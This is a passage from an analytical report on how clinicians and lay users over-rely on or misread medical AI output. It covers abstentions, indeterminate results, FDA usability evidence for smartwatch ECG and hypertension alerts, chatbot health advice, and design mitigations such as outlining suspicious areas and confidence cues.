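Combining failed analyses with other outcomes can also hide how often they occur. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening program, reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral. This total includes patients with eye disease, poor eyesight or images the AI could not grade. A hospital planning to use the AI would need to know the size of each group, because better lighting would help only the patients with ungradable images.

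### Indeterminate results in autism assessment

The ECG app and the Thai program mostly failed because of a poor recording or image. Canvas Dx, an aid for diagnosing autism in children aged 18 to 72 months, returns "Indeterminate" instead of positive or negative when the evidence does not allow a confident answer. According to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, the device combines questionnaires completed by a caregiver, a clinician and an analyst who watches videos of the child.

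Clinical AI often returns no result. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized products, describes an analysis of 254 children assessed with one program in ordinary use. The program gave a definite result for 63.0% of them, leaving about 94 without one. Its PPV was 92.4% and its NPV 97.6%, but these figures, like the ECG app's sensitivity, cover only the children who received a result. The review notes that indeterminate results are especially common in children with complex symptoms or other conditions, who may be the children pediatricians most want help assessing.

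*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* describes a small pilot in a specialist clinic. Six of 28 results (21.4%) were indeterminate, and clinicians diagnosed autism in two of these six children. Four of the six had other reported conditions, such as a language disorder or a general delay in development. A pediatrician who took "Indeterminate" to mean either "probably autism" or "probably not autism" would have been wrong about at least two of the six. With so few children, the true share of those with indeterminate results who have autism could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

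Four of the six clinicians in the pilot completed a survey, and all four were comfortable using the program and confident in its diagnoses. These answers are too general to show how the clinicians handled the six indeterminate results. In a specialist clinic, the next step is fairly obvious because the specialist can assess the child herself. A family doctor may have to put the child on a waiting list, and meanwhile an anxious parent may ask what "Indeterminate" means.

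### What people decide after an AI abstains

Developers can also design a program to abstain, an approach called selective prediction. The program shows its answer only when that answer is likely to be right and leaves the other cases to the user. Researchers often estimate the benefit by simulation, combining the program's answers with people's unaided answers on the cases it leaves to them. This assumes that people who know the program abstained decide as they would without it. Two experiments tested this assumption and got different results.

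Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 lay people photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked them to decide whether an animal was present. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants did not know this. With each photograph they saw either no message, a statement that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction. Each participant saw all four conditions on different photographs.

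Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder by suggesting that the photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long people looked.

Displaying the AI's uncertain prediction did more harm than good. On photographs that the AI had misjudged, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions. This suggests that adding "but probably normal" to "unable to decide", even for the sake of openness, could undo the benefit of saying "unable to decide". However, Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to differ for other tasks and for experts, and the participants were looking for animals in photographs, with nobody's health at stake.

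The medical experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It involved 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. As in the team's earlier study of biased models, the patients they assessed had acute respiratory failure and could have any combination of three conditions. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and chose treatments.

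Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of those six, the AI was mostly wrong about at least one condition. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the program hid the unreliable predictions, showed the rest, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was unreliable.

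| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given without need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving more needless treatments than they did without AI. But they missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. On this measure, the deferral message did as much harm as showing clinicians the wrong predictions. The researchers point out that missing a treatment may be worse than giving a needless one in acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

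Before they could continue, clinicians in the deferral group had to choose the correct meaning of the message, which was that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They could also look back at the instructions at any time. As with the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment, knowing the right interpretation was not enough to prevent errors.

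Some clinicians may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the displayed predictions may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If the screen shows "pneumonia: likely" and the model defers on heart failure, a physician may prescribe antibiotics and feel that she has found the cause. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because clinicians in the deferral group always saw some predictions beside the message. A third group for whom the AI withheld every prediction could have helped separate them. Until someone tests this, manufacturers should be careful about programs that return a finding for one condition and no result for another on the same screen.

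The same cause may explain the difference from the wildlife experiment, where Bondi's participants had only one question to answer and so no other prediction to distract them. Jabbour's clinicians, like Bondi's participants, may have taken the message as a sign that a case was difficult. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), but they still missed more treatments.

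Experience with decision-support software might limit the rise in missed treatments after the AI defers. Clinicians who had never used such software in their practice missed 43% of needed treatments after a deferral, compared with 30% without AI. For those who had used it, the figures were 37% and 35%. The researchers did not test whether this difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

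The experiment has two other weaknesses. As in the earlier study, the cases without AI always came first, so the clinicians may have been more tired during the cases with AI. Tiredness alone would not explain why missed treatments rose while needless treatments stayed level, however. The clinicians were also completing an online survey for a gift card, and no real patients were at risk.

However, the experiment tested selective prediction under more favorable conditions than those in real clinics, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide nearly all the wrong predictions. A program in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were likely to be wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites recent studies in which models rarely abstained in the cases where it mattered clinically. It also cites evidence that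 abstention can harm patients with conditions that were rare in the training data, even when a model's confidence seems accurate overall. In practice, clinicians could therefore both miss treatments after some deferrals and follow wrong predictions that the program failed to withhold.

### Trust after a failed analysis

Very few studies measure whether failed analyses change how people use a program later. Neither Bondi's team nor Jabbour's reported whether a deferral on one case affected how participants responded to the next prediction. The studies of Canvas Dx and the Thai clinics were not designed to measure this.

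Frequent rejections could lower or raise a user's trust in the program. A nurse who has had ten images rejected in a morning may stop taking the program seriously, much as frequent false alarms made Dixon's students slower to respond to correct alerts. Or she may conclude that a program that rejects so many images must be very sure of the results it does give. That conclusion would be reasonable for the ECG app, which was nearly always right when it classified a recording, but it could make her less likely to question a wrong result.

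Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning clinicians to see many or few failed analyses, then showing everyone the same correct and incorrect findings. Jabbour's data might already provide preliminary evidence, since both of her groups also saw correct predictions. If the clinicians who had seen deferrals followed the correct predictions more often than the other group, abstention may have increased their trust in the AI.

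## Lay users and automated findings at home

People who use diagnostic software at home usually cannot check whether its output is right, so manufacturers test whether users know when to see a doctor. Little has been published about these tests. Of the four FDA files on consumer heart and blood-pressure software discussed here, only one gives results, and these mostly describe what participants said they would do. Experiments with chatbots suggest that lay people often accept wrong health advice and have trouble recognizing it.

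### What a lay user can judge

A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can examine the tissue under it, but a watch owner who reads "Atrial Fibrillation" will probably understand little of the tracing. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI voices in self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have no training in interpreting symptoms, comparing possible diagnoses or judging how reliable an output is in their own case. This makes them easier to sway and less likely to notice wrong advice.

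A lay user knows how she feels. If her chest hurts or she has just fainted, she has evidence that her watch may lack, and that evidence should usually determine what she does. She also has a narrower decision to make than a physician does. She must choose whether to seek care, how soon, and whether to continue any current treatment.

Over-reliance takes a different form at home. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a false mark has made a commission error, but a watch owner who sees a doctor after a false alert has followed the instructions, and the doctor can check the finding. The dangerous errors at home are those that keep a clinician from getting involved. For example, a man might stay home with chest pain because his recording looks normal, or stop taking his blood thinner after a week of normal recordings.

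In both cases the software may have been right. A person can have a heart attack while the heart beats in a normal rhythm, and atrial fibrillation can come and go. The user is treating a correct answer to one question as the answer to another, so "following the AI when it is wrong" does not describe these errors well.

### The ECG app's usability test

FDA's 2018 file on the Apple ECG app, which Innolitics reproduces, lists four risks to health and the measures that control them.

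| Risk | Control measures |
|---|---|
| A poor signal leads to a missed rhythm problem | Clinical testing, human factors testing, labeling |
| Misinterpretation or over-reliance leads users to ignore acute symptoms, or to stop or change treatment for a heart condition | Human factors testing, labeling |
| A false negative delays further evaluation or treatment | Clinical testing, software checks, testing on existing data |
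| A false positive leads to unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing, software checks, testing on existing data, labeling |

FDA lists clinical testing as a control for three of the four risks, but not for over-reliance. That makes sense, since even an accurate app can lead someone to ignore chest pain. But human factors testing only reveals problems, and FDA ranks labeling among the weakest controls. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the test results.

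Apple tested 50 people in three groups:

- 17 people with diagnosed atrial fibrillation
- 17 people aged 22 to 64 without it
- 16 people aged 65 or older without it

Each group included people with and without smartphone experience. The app's labeling excludes the first group, people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, but they are likely to try it anyway and could wrongly stop their treatment.

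Apple defined the critical tasks as those where a user misunderstands the output or the app's limitations and fails to seek medical care when the results call for it. This definition fits a user who sees "Atrial Fibrillation" and does nothing. It fits less well with the first harm in the over-reliance row, ignoring acute symptoms, because there the need for care comes from the symptoms rather than the app's result. Apple set success criteria for each task and collected written answers and interviews. It may also have tested whether users ignore acute symptoms, but the public summary does not describe the scenarios.

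The summary also gives no error rates. All 50 participants may have succeeded, or several may have failed in ways that FDA considered acceptable. We do not know whether the people with atrial fibrillation were more inclined to change their medication, or whether anyone took "Inconclusive" for an all-clear. Even if all 17 people in a group succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 16%.

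The app's symptom list would have made it easy to build an informative test scenario. After each recording, users can select symptoms from the list, which includes fainting and chest tightness or pain. A moderator could have given a participant a "Sinus Rhythm" result and a card describing chest pain, then asked what she would do next. The right answer is to call emergency services. A participant who decided to rest and record again would have made the error that worried FDA.

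### When the watch stays silent

Apple's irregular-rhythm notification works in the background, and the user cannot start a check. According to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, the software examines the pulse while the user is still and sends a notification if five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. It discards poor-quality readings without telling the user. FDA (2018) listed over-reliance as a risk for this product too, in nearly the same words and with the same two controls.

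Most users will never receive a notification, so the usability test had to cover how they would interpret not getting one. Apple recruited 16 people with an active interest in monitoring their heart rhythm and 21 without one. Participants set up the app, waited about an hour, and then spent about 30 minutes in a simulated home. Of the 37 participants, 36 indicated that not getting a notification would not affect their medical decisions. All 35 who received a notification said they would not reduce their care if they had acute symptoms. FDA does not explain in its summary why the second figure covers only 35 people.

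These are good results for a test of understanding, but weaker evidence about behavior, because participants were predicting their own decisions an hour after reading the setup screens. Skitka's students also knew the rule in the flight simulation, and many broke it when the aid was wrong. Participants in this test went minutes without an alert, whereas a real user may wear the watch for two years without one. If she then puts off seeing a doctor about a fluttering heartbeat, she may not realize that the watch influenced her.

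A more demanding test would describe palpitations and lightheadedness to two groups of people, tell only one group that their watch had sent no notification, and ask both what they would do. If fewer people in that group said they would seek care, the lack of a notification would be the likely reason.

### Replacing a cardiologist with a usability test

KardiaMobile is a small device that records an ECG through a smartphone. In the version before 2020, new consumers could not see their first recording until a cardiologist had reviewed it. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer, AliveCor, wanted to drop this step to make setup easier for patients and improve its own efficiency. FDA cleared the change in January 2020.

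AliveCor argued that dropping the review added no risk, because a clinician had read only each patient's first recording and patients handled later ones on their own. This is reasonable for later recordings, but a cardiologist looking at the first one might have noticed a problem that the algorithm does not look for.

The company supported the change with a usability study. It concluded that lay users could use the device with on-screen guidance alone, understood its output, and knew when to seek care "regardless of the output of the device". The study was right to test the last point, because someone with acute symptoms needs care whatever the screen shows. The public summary does not report the number of participants, the scenarios tested or any failures. These details matter more here than for a typical product, because the company used the study to justify removing a clinician.

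### Blood pressure and false reassurance

In September 2025, FDA cleared a feature that uses the Apple Watch's optical sensor to look for signs of high blood pressure over 30-day periods. According to FDA's file, it detected 41.2% of people with hypertension and correctly gave no alert to 92.3% of those without it. Apple (2025) says it chose a threshold to keep false alarms rare. The feature detected 29.6% of people with stage 1 hypertension and 53.7% of those with the more severe stage 2, so it missed nearly half of the people who most needed a warning.

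False alarms are therefore a smaller concern with this product than false reassurance. In a JAMA research letter, Jordana Cohen and colleagues estimated how an alert, or its absence, changes the probability that a US adult has hypertension. Cohen's employer, the University of Pennsylvania, says the absence of an alert provides little reassurance. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (2026) gives the estimates for people aged 60 or older without a diagnosis. Their probability of having hypertension is 45% before screening, 81% after an alert and 34% without one.

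The table shows what this means for 100 such people, using the sensitivity and specificity in FDA's file.

| | Hypertension | No hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 4 |
| No alert | 26 | 51 |

About a third of the people who get no alert from the watch's high blood pressure feature have the condition. The absence of an alert reduces the odds of high blood pressure by only about a third, while a "Sinus Rhythm" result from the first ECG app reduced the odds of atrial fibrillation by a factor of about 60. A watch owner who has used both features could easily give the absence of an alert the same weight as a "Sinus Rhythm" result.

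A missing notification can also mean that the software had too little data to analyze. Users therefore cannot tell a failed analysis from a negative result, whereas the ECG app displays "Inconclusive".

FDA's file on Apple's hypertension notification feature covers human factors validation in one paragraph. It cites analyses, design changes and a final validation test, and concludes that the feature is safe and effective for its intended users. The paragraph does not report how many people took part, what they had to do, or whether anyone took the absence of a notification to mean they did not have hypertension. Apple says it conducted eight human factors studies, which helped it refine the setup process and the wording of notifications. The setup screens remind users that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification, which Apple says is meant to prevent over-reliance. Apple's paper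 gives no results for that reminder.

Japan's regulator, PMDA, had the usability work for a hypertension notification product evaluated against the international usability standard, and asked experts about the information users and health professionals would receive. Meeting that standard does not show how many users will be falsely reassured.

| Product | Participants in the public FDA file | Published result on over-reliance |
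|---|---|---|
| ECG app (2018) | 50 | None |
| Irregular-rhythm notification (2018) | 37 | 36 of 37 said silence would not affect their decisions; 35 of 35 would not reduce care with acute symptoms |
| KardiaMobile (2020) | Not given | Users knew when to seek care; no figures |
| Hypertension notification (2025) | Not given | General conclusion only; no figures |

The most recent of these files therefore contains less information about over-reliance than one from seven years earlier, although the absence of a finding is harder to interpret with the newer product.

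False reassurance would do harm mainly by leading users to skip blood pressure checks. According to the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?*, guidelines recommend annual screening for people over 40, and screening every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. An estimated 30 million people in the United States use an Apple Watch. If even a small share of those eligible for the feature skipped a check because they had received no alert, many diagnoses could be delayed. This is a prediction, because Cohen's team calculated probabilities of disease and did not observe whether users skipped their checks.

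### What people did after an alert

The most detailed figures on care after an alert come from the MIPACT study, which gave Apple Watches and blood pressure monitors to 6,765 adult patients in Michigan. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* describes 86 participants who reported an irregular heart rate notification between March and July 2019 and met the criteria for follow-up. Of the 76 the researchers questioned, 32 (42.1%) said the notification had made them anxious.

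The researchers asked for six ECGs from the watch, and 59 people sent at least one. The recordings showed a normal rhythm in 52 people, atrial fibrillation in three and a slow heartbeat in two, and were indeterminate in two. People with a rhythm problem or a non-diagnostic recording received a monitor to wear for seven days. The monitor confirmed atrial fibrillation in two of the three people whose watch ECGs had shown it. Two other participants contacted their own doctors, who also diagnosed atrial fibrillation. After reviewing medical records three years later, the researchers counted five cases in total, about one for every 17 people with a notification.

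Some of the other notifications may have been correct. In the clinical study for Apple's irregular-rhythm feature, 57 people received a notification while wearing an ECG patch, and the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation for 78.9% of the notifications. But all 226 people in the analysis had received an earlier notification, and the patch found atrial fibrillation in only 41.6% of them during the following week. The rhythm can stop before anyone checks for it, and six 30-second recordings cover only three minutes, so a participant who took a normal ECG as proof that the alert was wrong could have been mistaken. MIPACT's participants were also younger on average (about 51, compared with 59), which may help explain why so few received a diagnosis.

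MIPACT provides less evidence about what people do on their own, because the researchers asked participants to report notifications and then decided who needed a monitor. At home, someone with an indeterminate ECG would have to decide whether to call a doctor. People who put off care because their watch sent no notification would not be among the 86.

*Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, an interview study of patients who used a watch to investigate symptoms, also found that abnormal automatic feedback could make them anxious. Normal feedback made them feel safe, and that reassurance could delay care. Some of their symptoms were too brief to record, so a normal ECG might have been taken after the problem had passed.

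Even a normal ECG can frighten people. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who had pain in the left side of his chest. He read too much into unremarkable ECGs from his smartwatch, panicked and went to an emergency department. One case cannot show how often this happens, but tests of the app's written result might miss this kind of error, because users can misread the tracing itself.

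Wearable users may also receive more care without clear benefit. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared 16,320 matched patients with known atrial fibrillation, with and without wearables, over 90 days. Wearable users received more health care, especially ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm, but the two groups had similar pulse rates. The devices may have prompted some of this care, but patients already considering ablation may also have been more likely to buy one. Pulse rate is also a limited measure of benefit, since a patient can have fewer symptoms at the same average pulse.

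### Asking a chatbot

A watch notification leaves the user to decide how urgently to seek care, whereas a chatbot often advises her directly. She also has to give the chatbot the information it uses, so its answer can be wrong because she left out a symptom. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

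*CARE-Bench* also cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues using written cases. The program recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. No patients took part, so the test did not measure how often users would reject the wrong advice.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested whether language models help people identify a possible condition and decide what kind of care to seek. The 1,298 participants were given written medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming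 a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The large gap in identifying conditions suggests that much of the problem arose in the exchange between person and model. People may have described the case incompletely or overlooked a correct suggestion among several. The level-of-care result is harder to interpret because the models were often wrong themselves. Some participants probably followed bad advice and others ignored good advice, but overall accuracy doesn't show how often each happened.

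Other experiments have looked more directly at whether people recognize wrong answers. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a recent MIT study in which people often trusted medical recommendations from AI more than those from clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. They were also less likely to question the AI's advice and more inclined to follow it. Being inclined to follow advice is weaker evidence than actually following it, but these people had clearly missed many of the errors.

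Lay readers also disagree with experts about which answers are good. Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT the kind of incomplete questions that people ask when diagnosing themselves, and had experts and non-experts grade its 94 answers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that both groups judged 31% of the answers correct and that agreement between them was 34%. The review notes that the study did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

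People could make up for their lack of expertise by checking another source, but access to AI may discourage this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with AI access checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. It also cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues of online information searches, in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense", though wrong medical advice can do the same.

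Repeated use could make checking rarer still. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* calls this "learned dependency", a habit of relying on AI that grows as people find it convenient and put less effort into evaluating its answers. A single-session experiment would miss most of this effect. Lay people can also rely on AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which some continued to avoid or distrust AI even when it explained its answers.

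In most of these experiments, participants judged written cases or other people's questions, so they couldn't check the advice against their own symptoms as lay users at home can. A woman with crushing chest pain might well ignore a chatbot that tells her to rest. Symptoms offer less protection when the advice concerns a gradual change in diet or medication. The TAIGHA paper mentions a ChatGPT user who followed its advice on cutting down on salt and ended up in the hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning). He had no symptoms to warn him when he needed to doubt the advice.

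## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

Manufacturers can probably reduce over-reliance somewhat by changing what a program displays and when, but the benefits in clinical experiments have been modest. Few of those experiments measured the drawbacks. If a warning makes radiologists suspicious of every mark the program makes, they will act on fewer false marks but also dismiss more real cancers. Researchers therefore have to test any such change with both correct and wrong outputs, and record how long people take.

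*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their attitudes and whether they followed the AI's advice. Without all three, it is hard to tell why an attempt to reduce over-reliance worked or failed.

### Why the label comes last

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks safeguards in the same order as FDA, with design changes first and labels and training last. Design changes rank first because they work every time, whoever is using the product. For example, a program that blocks analysis of a 16-year-old's ECG prevents that misuse whether the physician is tired or alert.

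A written warning works only if the user reads it, remembers it and applies it while a wrong result is on the screen. If, for example, 80% of users read a warning, 70% of those remember it months later, and half of those act on it when a result is wrong, the warning protects 28% of users.

The label "not a diagnosis" doesn't make the output easier to check or the check harder to skip. People in several of the experiments described earlier followed wrong output even though they knew they should verify it. The label can still inform lay users who didn't know the output wasn't a diagnosis. It also sets out what the manufacturer claims for the product and makes clear, after an error, who should have checked. A manufacturer should therefore keep the label but not use it as the main safeguard.

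Moving a warning from the manual to the screen helps users remember it, but they can still ignore it. Hiding the AI result until a radiologist has recorded her own reading is a stronger control, because she cannot skip the step. Stronger controls can also do more damage when badly chosen. For example, a filter that blocks doubtful findings will also block some correct ones.

### Outlining the suspicious area and keeping a record

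*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested two changes that would cost a manufacturer little. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

The radiologists read without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image, supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

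In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the company would delete them after each reading. In the last session the results stayed in the file and a box marked the most suspicious area on every "Abnormal" image. The table combines the main results with figures from the supplement by Bernstein and colleagues.

| Session | Cancers missed when AI wrongly showed "Normal" (4 images) | Needless follow-up when AI wrongly showed "Abnormal" (8 images) | Cancers followed up when AI was right (41 images) | Healthy patients cleared when AI was right (37 images) |
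|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same images) | 2.7% | 51.4% | 88.3% | 77.3% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% | 97.8% | 90.7% |

Wrong AI results clearly did harm, and the box and the promise of deletion each seem to have reduced that harm. Neither made the radiologists worse at using correct results, and with the box they followed up slightly more of the cancers that the AI had identified. Over all 90 images, these rates imply about 17 errors per radiologist without AI, 14 with a kept result, 13 with a deleted one and 12 with the box.

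These differences rest on very few decisions. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story, so the column for missed cancers contains 20 decisions per session. The box's apparent benefit for missed cancers (33.0% against 20.7%, p = 0.04) amounts to two or three decisions. Deletion lowered needless follow-up by about two decisions in 40 (p = 0.03). Neither deletion's effect on missed cancers nor the box's effect on needless follow-up was statistically significant.

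The box session also always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times. Practice could explain some of the improvement, especially for cancers the AI missed, because those images had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. That is possible, but it would be easier to believe if one group had seen the boxes first.

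The 2.7% baseline miss rate is probably too low. The researchers chose the images for wrong AI results partly because the radiologists had judged them well without AI. Some of that success must have been luck that would not have carried over to a second reading. Without AI, the radiologists missed 11.7% of the other 41 cancers. A rise from about 12% to 33% would still be serious, though smaller than a rise from 3%. This problem does not affect comparisons among the three AI sessions, which used the same images.

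The effect of deleting AI results fits the legal worries that radiologists reported in Del Gaizo's survey. An experiment with no real patients could not reproduce those worries, so the effect may be larger in clinical practice. But a hospital that deletes the results loses the data it needs to find out which dismissed flags were correct. It could keep the results and let radiologists record a short reason for disagreeing, although nobody seems to have tested whether this would remove the pressure to agree.

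### Making the output easier to check

A box on the image can help because it shows the radiologist where to look, so a false mark is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. That may be why the highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's experiment did so little to reduce over-reliance.

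Marking part of an image can also make people accept a wrong answer faster. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes an experiment that compared "local" explanations, which point to part of the image, with more general ones. When the AI was right, accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with general ones. When it was wrong, performance fell with both. Local explanations also made people more likely to accept a diagnosis and quicker to accept it.

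The format of written output also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* gives more detail on the earlier vignette study of written reasons, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MR image. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses carried a higher risk that they would follow wrong advice. This is a little surprising, because a list seems likely to encourage radiologists to consider alternatives, but they may stop once they find a plausible entry.

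User preference is a poor basis for choosing how to display AI output. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses with three displays of AI output and without AI output. The display affected how well they did, but they did not prefer the one that helped them most.

### Showing the program's confidence

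If a program displayed its confidence in each result, users could in theory reserve their skepticism for the uncertain ones. This works only if users respond sensibly to the displayed confidence and it is accurate. The X-ray program that Rainey and colleagues tested did not always display accurate confidence.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes a 2026 test in which nine physicians reviewed outlines a program had drawn on spinal MR scans. When they could also see the program's uncertainty, they rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and took about 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. Higher trust and faster review are good if the physicians still caught the bad outlines, but over-reliance could also produce both. A count of missed errors, unlike trust scores,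 would show whether it did.

Uncertain AI output can do harm even when clinicians can see that it is uncertain. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than most of them, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain AI output made performance worse.

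Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read cases where its confidence is high, with clinicians reading the rest, and showing AI output only to clinicians who are unsure. Letting the AI read cases alone goes well beyond supportive use. Showing its output only to unsure clinicians resembles selective prediction, which led to missed treatments in Jabbour's experiment.

The radiologists in Rajpurkar's study mostly under-relied on the AI. A general warning about AI errors would probably have made them perform worse, so a company should find out whether its users over-rely or under-rely on the AI before trying to correct them.

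### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a more elaborate warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. The same team ran the 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier.

In this trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control and treatment groups saw the same recommendations, but the treatment group also saw two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases), and the other gave a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a colored light.

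Three language models supplied the ratings. According to the trial's registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the judges was the model that had written the advice. The light depended on the average of their confidence ratings:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
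- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This randomized trial is encouraging, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

The overall score doesn't show which cases the physicians improved on. If it averages all six cases equally, the cues could have raised scores by about 15 points on the three flawed cases without changing the others, or raised them by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the rest because physicians had begun to doubt good advice. A company would need to know which happened and how long the physicians took, but time per case was not among the trial's registered outcomes.

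The two cues always appeared together, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. The benchmark accuracy was the same for every case, so by itself it could only make physicians more or less wary in general. The light changed from case to case, so it could have helped them tell good advice from bad.

### When the warning is wrong

A warning light is itself a diagnostic test that detects bad advice instead of disease, and it has its own false positives and false negatives. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 15% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations if half of them were wrong, as in the trial, and if only a tenth were.

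| | Half of the advice wrong | A tenth of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on wrong advice | 400 | 80 |
| Red light on correct advice | 75 | 135 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 20 |

With a better adviser, most red lights would be false alarms, shown on correct advice. A physician who obeyed them all would reject 135 good recommendations, and one who learned to distrust them might ignore the 80 that were justified.

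The 20 wrong recommendations without a red light may be more dangerous. A physician who would have checked a recommendation shown with no light may accept one with an orange or green light without checking it, because it appears to have passed a check by three language models.

The lights in Qazi's trial were probably more accurate than they would be in daily use. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so GPT-5.1 was checking text that differed from its own answer. In a clinic it would be checking its own mistakes, which it is more likely to rate as correct. The other two models may make some of the same mistakes, because all three share much of their training text.

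Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 90% and the three models gave ratings of 98%, 97% and 78%, the average would be 91% and the light would be orange. The physician would get no separate warning that one rating was much lower than the other two.

Even an accurate number can distort judgment. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a study outside medicine, notes that a figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and may anchor a teacher's opinion before she has read the essay carefully. A rating beside a diagnosis could anchor a physician's judgment in the same way.

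Researchers could measure how much harm a wrong cue does by giving some correct recommendations a red light and some flawed ones a green light, then comparing these with the same recommendations shown without a light. Qazi's comparison of physicians with and without the cues cannot separate that harm from the benefit of correct cues.

### Answering before seeing the AI

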